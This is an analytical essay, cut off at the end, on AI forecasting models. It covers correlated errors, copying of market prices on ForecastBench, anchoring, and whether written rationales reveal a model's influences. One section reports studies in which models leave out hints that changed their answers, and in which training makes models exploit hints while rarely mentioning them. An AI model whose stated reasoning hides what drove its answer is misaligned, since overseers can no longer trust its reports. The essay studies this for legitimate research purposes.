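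The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose each event has a true 50% chance, and two forecasters' answers scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecasters share no evidence, but their errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. The measured correlation therefore cannot be used in the formula for the effective number. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but the contrast is meaningful only if both figures use the same definition of error and similar questions.

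*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, by Igor Douven, avoids part of this problem by examining which models are useful in combination. Douven gave 15 models questions from Manifold without showing them the market price or letting them search. He trained a statistical method for weighting the models on 160 questions and tested it on 94 that resolved after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. Models with unusual errors tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight (−0.08).

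The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence is modest. A correlation of 0.48 across only 15 models could be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the best combination did barely better than that, while the simple average did worse. The weighted combination beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a few.

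*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on questions from the Metaculus AI Benchmark. It found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, so further forecasts from the same or similar models add little. Grok 4 contributed more than its share to the best combinations because its forecasts were less similar to the other models'.

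The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that, in general, a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can be more useful than a stronger one that repeats what others have contributed. For example, averaging two forecasts with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.94 reduces the variance only to 0.97. Replacing one of them with an independent forecast that has twice the error variance reduces the variance of the average to 0.75.

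But a different forecast is useful only if it is also somewhat accurate. In *TimeSeek*, the model Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation, 0.193, but forecast poorly even on markets priced near 50%, where most of the other models did well. Models from different companies may also make similar errors, so *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) uses models' reasoning traces to measure how they differ before choosing which ones to combine.

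The overlap in models' errors may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after discounting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The tests used benchmark questions with known answers, so it is still unclear whether forecasting errors are converging in the same way.

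Models could also resemble a human crowd whose forecasts they have never seen, because they learned from what people wrote. Spiro compared the average biases of models and Metaculus users across five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and −0.28 for later questions. Each correlation is based on only five points, so both are weak evidence.

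Models might also influence crowd forecasts, if people consult them before forecasting. Spiro followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Community predictions moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and once he accounted for that, he found no clear influence of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Agreement between a model and a community prediction recorded in 2026 could therefore partly reflect forecasters' own use of models.

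### What changes when models see the crowd's number

In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models that had not seen a human forecast. The result was statistically indistinguishable from the combined forecast of 925 people, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. In a separate study in the same paper, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the human median, but averaging their original forecasts with the human ones was more accurate still.

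Each model's gain fits the theory, as does the better result from keeping the two sources apart until the end. But these results measure accuracy, not how much more alike the models' errors became. A direct test would ask the same models the same questions with the number shown and with it withheld, then compare the error correlations. Because the outcomes are the same in both conditions, the inflation that affects Spiro's figure could not by itself produce a difference.

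A model can see the crowd's number without its errors becoming more like the crowd's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a summary of human forecasts and asks it to err on the opposite side. If people are probably too low, the model should go too high, so that the errors cancel when the two forecasts are averaged. This requires the model to know which way the crowd is wrong, and if it guesses wrong, it makes the average worse.

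Forecasts that cluster around the price can still contain private information in their small differences from it. If ten models see a price of 60%, each give it a weight of 0.8, and answer 62% on average, their private estimates must average 70%, because 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62. Da and Huang note in their 2015 draft that anyone who knows the weight can recover the private estimates this way, but that the weight is usually unknown. A small error in the weight can change the result substantially. The same answers would imply private estimates averaging 80% at a weight of 0.9, and 64% at a weight of 0.5.

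## How far do models move toward a price they are shown?

In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave the same models the same questions with and without the market price (the freeze value) in the prompt. Most models scored better on market questions when the prompt included the price.

| Model and prompt | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
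| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.155 | 0.117 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scratchpad | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, scratchpad | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o, scratchpad | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| Claude 3 Opus, scratchpad | 0.149 | 0.129 |

A zero-shot prompt asks for the probability straight away, without the scratchpad's steps.

Seeing the price did not help every model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the scratchpad prompt, scored slightly worse overall with the price (0.150) than without it (0.147). Adding news articles to a prompt that already contained the price worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's market score from 0.107 to 0.112. The comparison had only 76 market questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

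The larger improvements are also hard to interpret. Some of the questions were still open, and Karger and colleagues scored those against the platform's latest crowd forecast, so a model that moved towards the number in the prompt tended to score better whether or not the crowd was right.

### GPT-4.5 and the trend on market questions

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that several models were copying the price. Their main example was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025 that led the ranking on market questions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

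The median is the most informative of these figures. Correlation misses some kinds of disagreement, so a model that halved every price would still correlate perfectly with the market. Correlation also tends to be high when many prices are near 0% or 100%, as they are on ForecastBench. If the prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, for example, forecasts with a correlation of 0.994 could still typically differ from them by nearly 4 points. Exact matches can be coincidental, since a model may well answer 1% when the market price is also 1%. But a forecaster working independently would be very unlikely to land within half a point of the market on half of all questions.

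The post gives no comparable figures for GPT-4.5 when it wasn't shown the price, so readers can't tell how many of the close matches the model would have produced anyway.

Copying the price makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a model gives the price 80% of the weight and its own estimate 20%, and the errors in the two are independent. Only 4% (0.2²) of the error variance in its own estimate then carries over to the final forecast. If a newer model's own estimates are better by 0.05 Brier points, its final score improves by only 0.002. If a model copies the price exactly, its score doesn't improve at all, however much better its own estimates become.

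ForecastBench's trends fit this explanation. The best Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that had the price, and by 0.036 a year on the baseline board, which withholds it. Models without the price probably improved faster partly because they started from worse scores and had more room to improve. GPT-4.5 also stayed at the top of the ranking even though several newer models had joined the benchmark.

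Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated the slower trend, which implied that models would match superforecasters on market questions in March 2026, with a 95% interval from March 2025 to December 2028. But if models improve mainly by copying the price more closely, the trend has to stop at the score earned by submitting the shown price unchanged. By Dominus's figures, that score is 4.67 Brier Index points below the superforecasters' score, so closer copying alone would never close the gap.

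The shown price is usually ten days old by the due date, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better by looking up the current one. Dominus's figures suggest that copying the due-date price would score 72.26 on the Brier Index, against 70.93 for the shown price, a gain of 1.33 points that requires a web search but no analysis.

### The same models with and without the price

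In the preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, re-examined the July 2024 round after most of its market questions had resolved. The preprint analyses 46 matched pairs from 17 model families. The members of each pair differed only in whether the prompt contained the price.

In every family, forecasts moved closer to the price when the model could see it. The average distance fell by 7.7 percentage points in the median family. Brier scores also improved in every family, by a median of 0.033, but the models still added almost no information beyond the price. These scores are based on actual outcomes, so they avoid the circularity of the 2024 scores.

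The 17 model families provide stronger evidence about movement toward the price than about accuracy, because each family could have ignored the price. They all answered the same questions and saw the same prices, so if the prices in that round happened to be unusually accurate, every family would have benefited, and the 17 improvements would partly reflect the same luck.

The models of 2024 followed the price much less closely than GPT-4.5 did later. Vaticinus Research reports that the variance inflation factor, which rises as forecasts and prices become more alike, increased from 1.3 to 1.6 when the models had the price. The factor here equals 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between forecasts and prices in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so r rose from about 0.48 to 0.61. GPT-4.5's 0.994 is a correlation between plain probabilities, so the figures are not directly comparable,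 but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Dominus ran a larger comparison, with 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs of ForecastBench's own models. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The score improved in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. Both forecasts in a pair answer the same question, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the improvement.

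In both analyses, models forecast better when shown the price, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. Converted to Brier scores, Dominus's medians are about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. This improvement of 0.133 is four times the 0.033 in the preprint. Dominus used data from many rounds, and newer models may follow the price more closely than those of July 2024 did, but the analyses also differ in their questions and in how they summarise the results. Neither has been peer reviewed.

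How far a model moves toward a price also depends on the prompt's instructions for using that price, as Kim and colleagues found with earnings-call contracts. ForecastBench's prompts include no such instructions.

### Why models with the price score worse than the price

Models that were shown the market price in Dominus's comparison scored 68.1, but would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price unchanged. Vaticinus Research found a similar shortfall in the July 2024 round. The market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt, the best of which was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, at 0.100.

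A little algebra shows where the shortfall comes from. Let p be the price, f the model's forecast and o the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The model's score minus the price's score is

(f − o)² − (p − o)² = (f − p)² + 2(f − p)(p − o).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, which always counts as a penalty. The second term is negative when the model has moved from the price towards the outcome, and this improves the model's score. If the model's departures from the price are unrelated to whether the price was too high or too low, the second term averages zero and only the penalty remains.

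Suppose the price is 20% and a model answers 30%. If the event happens, the model's Brier score is 0.49 and the price's is 0.64, so the model does better by 0.15 (lower scores are better). If the event does not happen, the model scores 0.09 and the price scores 0.04, so the model does worse by 0.05. If the true chance is 20%, the model's expected score is worse by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 gap between the two forecasts. The two expected scores are equal when the true chance is 25%. Departing from the price therefore improves the expected score only when the true chance is closer to the model's forecast than to the price.

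The models in Dominus's comparison had Brier scores about 0.017 worse than the price's. Uninformative departures from the price, typically of 13 percentage points, would produce this gap, since 0.13² is about 0.017. If some departures were informative, the models must have moved further than that from the price to get the same score.

Without the price, the models scored 51.5, close to the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Their own estimates therefore gave little justification for departing so far from the market price.

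These scores also allow a rough estimate of how much weight the models gave the price. This assumes that each model averages the price with its own estimate, giving the price weight w, and that its disagreements with the price contain no useful information. Its shortfall when shown the price is then (1 − w)² times its shortfall without it. The two shortfalls are about 0.017 and 0.151, so w is about 0.66. On these assumptions, the models gave the price a weight of about two-thirds and would have scored better by giving it all the weight.

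This is a much higher weight than people usually give to advice, but the typical model in these runs would still have scored better by following the crowd more. The usual worry about AI forecasters is the opposite, that they follow the crowd too much. The average may combine models that copy almost everything with models that copy very little. The comparison with 70.93 is approximate, because Dominus calculated that figure for the whole pool of resolved questions, and the 30 runs may have had somewhat easier or harder ones.

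### Copying among leading entries in 2026

Some of the leading outside entries on the tournament board stay very close to the market price. Dominus counted a forecast as copied if it was within half a percentage point of the price, and listed the highest copying rates among the top 30 entries.

| Entry | Forecasts within half a point of the price |
|---|---|
| red-lizard | 67% |
| blue-turtle | 58% |
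| green-plant | 47% |
| blue-croc | 45% |
| voicetree-axiom entries | 42% |
| big-green-leaf | 41% |

GPT-4.5's median distance from the market price is half a point, so about half of its forecasts would count as copied. By this measure, red-lizard and blue-turtle follow the market even more closely.

Most entries do not closely copy the market price. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts, each covering at least 50 resolved market questions. Only 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine were above 0.99. Close copying should be more common near the top of the leaderboard, because staying close to an accurate price is a good way to score well.

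Outside teams have not published their prompts, so readers can't tell from the rates how the forecasts were produced. A near-copy could come from the freeze value in the question file, from a live price the model found through a search, or from a developer's code that averages the model's forecast with the price afterward. With such code, the published forecast follows the market even if the language model never saw the price.

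A model's forecast can also agree with the market price when the model hasn't seen it, mostly on questions whose outcome already looks nearly certain. The copying rate on questions priced between 10% and 90% would be more informative, as would the rate for models that never received the price. Dominus also warns that widening the threshold slightly raises the rates steeply.

A benchmark's own rules can also add copies of the crowd forecast to an entry. In 2024, Karger and colleagues filled in missing forecasts on market questions with the crowd forecast from the due date, so that a team would gain no advantage from fetching the price itself. Dominus excluded these filled-in forecasts, and anyone repeating the count would need to do the same.

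Questions whose price moved during the ten days could help narrow down the explanation. If the price rose from 30% to 45% and an entry still answered 30%, it probably relied on the question file. An answer of 45% would suggest that the entry used a live price or analyzed the same news. A pattern over many questions would be fairly good evidence of which number an entry's answers resemble, but it would not show whether the model itself moved toward that number or a rule in the developer's code adjusted its answers.

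### Experiments with irrelevant and false numbers

A model may have good reason to move toward a real market price, but not toward an irrelevant number. Several experiments have used irrelevant numbers to test language models for anchoring.

In one such design, from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then estimates the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The researchers wrote 40 such questions on ten topics. The slot machine serves the same purpose as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

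Language models do anchor in such tests, though how much seems to vary a lot. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), models passed only 8% to 18% of the anchoring scenarios. They relied on arbitrary values even when the scenario made clear that these were uninformative. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the effect inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Low and high anchors acted through much the same internal pathways. Training a model to follow instructions appeared to change which pathways mattered most.

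It is unclear whether more capable models resist anchors better. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, summarises conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models when the models negotiated prices. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still anchored when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number. If that holds for forecasting, telling a model to ignore a market price would not reliably stop the price from influencing its forecast.

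Jhang's own experiment separates anchoring from trust in a source. A model has to estimate a factual quantity after seeing a number that is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In one version the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other the same number comes from a "reliable reference source". Jhang measures the pull of the numbers as

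anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the anchors. Suppose the true value is 600, so the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 660 and 540 when the numbers are random has an index of about 0.25, which is pure anchoring. If it answers 750 and 500 when the numbers come from a reliable source, the index is 0.5, and the extra 0.25 reflects its trust in the source.

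In a study of business decisions, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) ask Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend prices, and they separate the influence of a suggested price from that of the authority behind the suggestion. A crowd forecast combines these two influences, because it is a number backed by the authority of a market.

None of these experiments uses forecasting questions, so the results may not carry over to forecasting. No known study gives models a false crowd forecast for an open question. Jhang notes that a model that already knows a fact can reasonably ignore both the random number and the supposedly reliable one. A model cannot already know the outcome of an open question, so a number in the prompt may influence it more. A random number may also be harder to dismiss when it is presented as the probability of the event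 being forecast than when it comes from a slot machine.

Jhang's design would be easy to adapt to open forecasting questions. The two anchors could be probabilities such as 30% and 60%, and the index could use odds instead of quantities. Researchers would not have to wait for the questions to resolve, because the index measures only how far the model moves.

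## Do the written reasons reveal that a model followed the crowd?

Running a model with and without the price shows how far the price moves its forecast, but most readers have only one forecast and the reasons published with it. Those reasons are informative when they cite a market as the basis for the number, or when they give a checkable fact for departing from the crowd. They are much less informative if they never mention the price.

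Reasoning models first write out their working, often at length, and then give an answer with a shorter explanation for the user. Published rationales are usually these shorter explanations, which don't always mention the same influences as the working.

### What to look for in a trace

The easiest check is whether the model mentions the price. A coder (a person or another model that labels the text) should separately record whether the model gives the price as a reason for its answer. A model that writes "the market is at 45%, but the evidence points lower" mentions the price without giving it as a reason. Mentions also depend on the prompt. Kim and colleagues instructed their model to evaluate the market probability as a baseline, so its traces should discuss the price whether or not it affected the forecast.

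The order of the steps is harder to interpret, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. The price can therefore influence a base rate (how often similar events happen) or a first estimate, even if the model gives it before mentioning the price. The initial probability in ForecastBench's scratchpad prompt has this problem whenever the prompt also contains the price. An independent estimate has to come from a separate run without the price.

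A careful forecaster also looks for reasons the price might be wrong, such as news from after the price was recorded, thin trading, or a detail in the question's rules that traders may have overlooked. A trace that lists only evidence supporting the price could reflect a one-sided search, though sometimes the evidence really is one-sided.

Finally, a coder can check whether the answer follows from the stated evidence. Suppose a model starts from a base rate of 25%, adds one piece of evidence that it calls weakly favourable, and answers 60%. The odds have risen from 0.33 to 1.5, which would require evidence 4.5 times as likely to appear if the event were going to happen as if it were not. Weak evidence can't justify that increase, so something the model left out must have raised the number.

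### An invented pair of traces

The two traces below are invented. In both, a model forecasts on 1 September whether a new metro line will carry paying passengers before 1 December. The market price is 45%, and only the second prompt includes it.

**Price withheld (invented)**

| Line | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator expects to open the line in November. | Evidence for yes |
| 2 | Three of twelve similar lines opened by the date announced at this stage, so I start at 25%. | Base rate and first estimate |
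| 3 | Test trains began running on schedule last week, which takes me to 35%. | Evidence for yes, with its effect stated |
| 4 | The safety certificate is still missing, and the last line waited four months for one. I go down to 20%. | Evidence for no, with its effect stated |
| 5 | Final answer: 20%. | Follows from lines 2 to 4 |

**Price revealed (invented)**

| Line | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
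| 1 | The market is at 45%. | Price mentioned before any estimate |
| 2 | Three of twelve similar lines opened by the announced date, which suggests 25%. | Base rate, after the price |
| 3 | Test trains began running on schedule last week, so this line is doing better than most. | Evidence for yes, effect not stated |
| 4 | The safety certificate is still missing, but traders presumably know that. | Evidence against the price, set aside because of the price |
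| 5 | Final answer: 43%. | Does not follow from lines 2 to 4 without the price |

The model cites almost the same facts in both traces but answers 20% in one and 43% in the other. If the 20% counts as its initial estimate, the weight on advice is (43 − 20) / (45 − 20) = 0.92.

In line 4 of the second trace, the model defers to the market price. That may be reasonable if the missing certificate was public knowledge when the price was recorded, but the model never checks the date.

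Suppose the model had still answered 43% but had left out line 1 and written in line 4 that certificates sometimes arrive quickly. The text would read like ordinary analysis. A reader could discover the price's influence only by comparing this answer with the 20% the same model gave without the price. One run of each prompt would not be enough, because a model's answers vary between runs. If its answers without the price ranged from 15% to 45%, a single 43% with the price could be ordinary variation.

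### Rationales that cite a market

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The details come from *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts. The newspaper tested the system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on the model's knowledge cut-off to keep out later information. The AI did as well as the market, but no better.

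The system's rationales suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two such sources, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, as its "outside view" anchors. FedWatch converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities for each possible decision.

The term "outside view" is a poor fit for a futures price. It normally means an estimate based on how often similar events have happened, which a forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. A futures price already reflects many of those details. If the system starts from the price and adjusts it for an inflation report that traders have already read, it counts the report twice.

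The stated reliance on trackers and the equal accuracy both suggest that the system mostly followed the market, which is reasonable when the market is this busy. But Good Judgment quotes only two rationales, and it goes too far in concluding that a system anchored to market trackers will simply move with the market. The company reports that the AI's forecast fell below 90% before the September 2025 meeting while the market was in the low 90s, so the AI wasn't just repeating the price.

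Good Judgment also points out that superforecasters held at 100% before that meeting and that the Fed did cut rates. This is weak evidence that they judged better than the market. A forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than the market's 92% only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, and one cut can't show that it was.

Superforecasters also saw a crowd forecast in ForecastBench's survey, and they cite it too. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a more confident crowd. A rule that discounted any forecast citing the price would discount these forecasts as well.

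### What Bright Line Watch's rationales show

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) offers a larger set of AI rationales. In it, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compared the Metaculus community prediction with forecasts from three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The questions covered events such as mass pardons and losing candidates refusing to concede. The group's searchable companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), presents the reasons as each system supplied them.

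The report does not state whether the systems saw the Metaculus forecasts or count how often their rationales refer to Metaculus or to markets. Such a count would be useful but easy to misread, because the rationales differ greatly in length. Preseen's averaged 1,513 words, FutureSearch's 404 and Mantic's 220. Preseen's have more room for a passing mention of a market, so the lack of a mention in Mantic's would be weaker evidence that the system did not use one.

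For events in 2027–2028, the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 with the community prediction. Several of these events had already happened in 2025–2026, and anyone who knew that would give them a high probability of happening again. This explains much of the correlation more simply than crowd-following does. Among events that had not yet happened, the correlation was 0.65. The AI forecasts were also two to eight weeks older than the Metaculus figures they were compared with, so the systems could only have copied earlier figures.

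For 2025–2026, the correlation was just 0.30, and the rationales explain some of the largest disagreements. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive position. The community prediction was 7%. Preseen answered 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because a former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's criteria. Mantic answered 24%, and its rationale did not discuss her candidacy. Metaculus then resolved the question as yes.

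Two systems gave forecasts far from the crowd's and cited a specific fact that explained the whole gap and turned out to be correct. That is about as good as evidence of independent work gets in a published rationale. FutureSearch did much the same on a question about government contracts for political donors, where it answered 92% and the crowd answered 13%.

A forecast that departs from the crowd can also be independent and probably wrong. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose an existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and FutureSearch gave 61%, compared with 3% on Metaculus. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence the two systems cited insufficient to recommend resolving the question. Mantic stayed within 11 points of the community prediction on this and three similar questions. That closeness may not mean it was following the crowd, because it gave a 6% chance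 that the president's net worth would quadruple when the crowd was at 33%. The other two systems gave similar answers to that question, 9% from Preseen and 5% from FutureSearch.

Preseen often describes several scenarios, weights each one, and adds up the results. A coder can verify the sum but not where the weights came from. Suppose an event has an 80% chance in one scenario and a 20% chance in the other. The forecast is 38% with weights of 30% and 70%, and 50% with equal weights. A model can therefore reach any number between 20% and 80% by choosing the weights, and its arithmetic will still be correct.

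Models can also choose which period to take a base rate from. In predicting investigations of political opponents, the systems disagreed on whether to use the whole period since Watergate or only 2025–2026. Both choices are defensible, but they give very different base rates. A model that has seen a high price could choose the period that supports it without mentioning the price.

### Does silence about the price mean independence?

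To test whether models disclose what influenced them, researchers have added hints to multiple-choice questions. The preprint *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes one of the largest of these experiments, which tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions from two benchmarks of academic knowledge.

Each model first answered a question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint, for example, attributed that option to a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested option. In those cases, a separate model judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

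Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the traces acknowledged this in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

| Type of hint | Influenced answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
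| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Earlier work found lower rates. According to Young's summary of a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

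These rates allow a rough estimate of how often a model has followed the price when it doesn't say so. Assume that half of its forecasts follow the price and that it never claims to have followed the price when it hasn't. If it acknowledges 54% of the forecasts that do follow the price, a forecast with no acknowledgment has a 32% chance of having followed it, down from 50%. That chance is 43% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acknowledgment rate of 25%, and 9% at 90%, the highest rate in Young's experiment.

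The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. In a second method, Young accepted any trace that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. By this method, 97.3% of traces acknowledged the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9% when the judge had to find that the answer depended on it. Models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often gave other reasons for their answer. A search for the word "market" in forecasting rationales would likewise count rationales that mentioned the market but gave other reasons for the forecast.

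Published rationales may reveal less than the reasoning behind them. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, calls this gap approximate because of the keyword method. Young describes the models as suppressing what they know, which seems too strong. The prompt asked them to select one option, and there is little reason to discuss a hint in a short answer to such a question. Still, anyone who can read only the final rationale should expect to miss much of what the reasoning would show.

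Training may make models less likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Young reports that reinforcement learning by Chen and colleagues led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A forecaster trained only on its scores could likewise learn to follow a good market price without mentioning it, because only following the price improves the score.

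### How closely does a hint resemble a market price?

The expert's opinion is the closest of Young's hints to a crowd forecast, because both give an answer from a source that deserves some trust. But Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, whereas a market price is usually informative. In another experiment that Young summarises, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If forecasting models behave similarly, they would rarely acknowledge that a helpful price influenced their forecast.

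On the other hand, there is no obvious reason why a model would conceal its use of a price that the prompt openly provides as information. The system in the Financial Times test cited its market sources without an experimenter having to expose its use of them. Models could therefore acknowledge using prices more or less often than they acknowledge using hints.

The experiments also detect only complete changes of answer. If a hint makes a model slightly less sure of its original choice, the model looks uninfluenced, whereas a price can move a forecast from 20% to 28%. Researchers would have to run each prompt many times to detect such small shifts, and even then they could estimate only the average influence, not which individual forecasts changed because of the price.

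*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. In the metro example, a price of 45% might lead the model to look for reasons the certificate could arrive early. If it finds some and they raise its forecast, a trace listing those reasons is accurate, but it leaves out why the model looked for them.

Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning trace. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young cites, cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the model's answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task. To adapt the test to forecasting, researchers could take the reasoning from a run with the price, remove any mention of the price, and give the rest to the same model in a prompt that omits the price. If the model still answered 43%, the written reasons would be enough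 to produce the forecast. If it went back to 20%, the price must have influenced the original forecast in a way that the written reasons did not capture.

### Does more reasoning weaken an anchor?

An experiment on irrelevant anchors gives reason for caution about treating a long, careful rationale as a sign of independent work. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models five business scenarios for each of six cognitive biases. The models answered every prompt ten times. Only anchoring appeared in the direction familiar from human experiments, and no model's overall bias fell reliably as it reasoned for longer.

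Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (short units of text), but GPT-5.1 used only about 118 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620, so the experiment did not test very long reasoning in every model. The result is a reason not to trust a trace just because it is long, but it can't rule out that much more reasoning would help.

A simpler change seemed to work better. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, a model that mentions the price could be less anchored to it than one that doesn't. But the anchors in these scenarios were irrelevant, and restating an informative price might have a different effect.

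The model's confidence may matter more than the length of its reasoning. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Models have more reason to be unsure about the future than about facts they have learned. Researchers could measure this uncertainty by running a model repeatedly without the price and checking how much its answers vary. This is probably a better guide than how confident its rationale sounds.

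### When traces look alike

Suppose five models see the price of 45% for the metro line, and all of them answer between 42% and 45%. Their traces may hint at why. If the models start from base rates as different as 10% and 60% but still finish this close together, their stated evidence doesn't explain the agreement, and the price probably does. If all five cite the same three lines out of twelve and the same news article, shared evidence could explain it instead.

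The models might also agree because they have all done the same calculation correctly. In the earlier example, the price was 29% for an event that had to happen within 20 days, and the right answer after ten days without the event was about 16%. If five models all answer 16%, they have all moved away from the price for a reason that a reader can verify.

Similar reasoning doesn't rule out a shared anchor, because the price can influence which evidence the models select. All five might have chosen a more pessimistic set of comparable metro lines if the price had been 15%. Running the same models without the price would show whether they still choose the same comparisons.

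No systematic comparison of reasoning traces with the price shown and withheld seems to have been published, though one could easily have been missed. Dominus compared the scores of paired ForecastBench runs, not the reasons. A comparison of reasons would need many questions, several runs of each prompt, and coders who did not know which condition a trace came from. Any mention of the price would reveal the condition, so someone would first have to remove those mentions and code them separately.

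ForecastBench's scratchpad prompt already produces the model's initial probability, which would be especially useful in such a study. If initial probabilities are much closer to the price when it is revealed than when it is withheld, the price has influenced the model before its first estimate. If they are about the same in both conditions and only the final answers differ, the influence comes later, where the written reasons are more likely to explain it.

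## Can the crowd's number be kept from a model?

Comparing a model's forecasts with and without the price assumes that leaving the price out of the prompt keeps it from the model. That is nearly true of a model with no search or other tools. But a model that can search may open the market's page or read an article that quotes the odds, and its forecast then depends on the price even though the prompt omitted it.

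Researchers who test models on past events have paid more attention to leaked outcomes than to leaked prices. A leaked outcome makes a model look more accurate than the market, while a leaked price makes it look as if it reached the market's forecast independently. Filtering out everything published after the forecast date doesn't remove the price, because it was already public by then. Testing live on open questions rules out leaked outcomes but doesn't hide the price either.

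### How the price reaches a model

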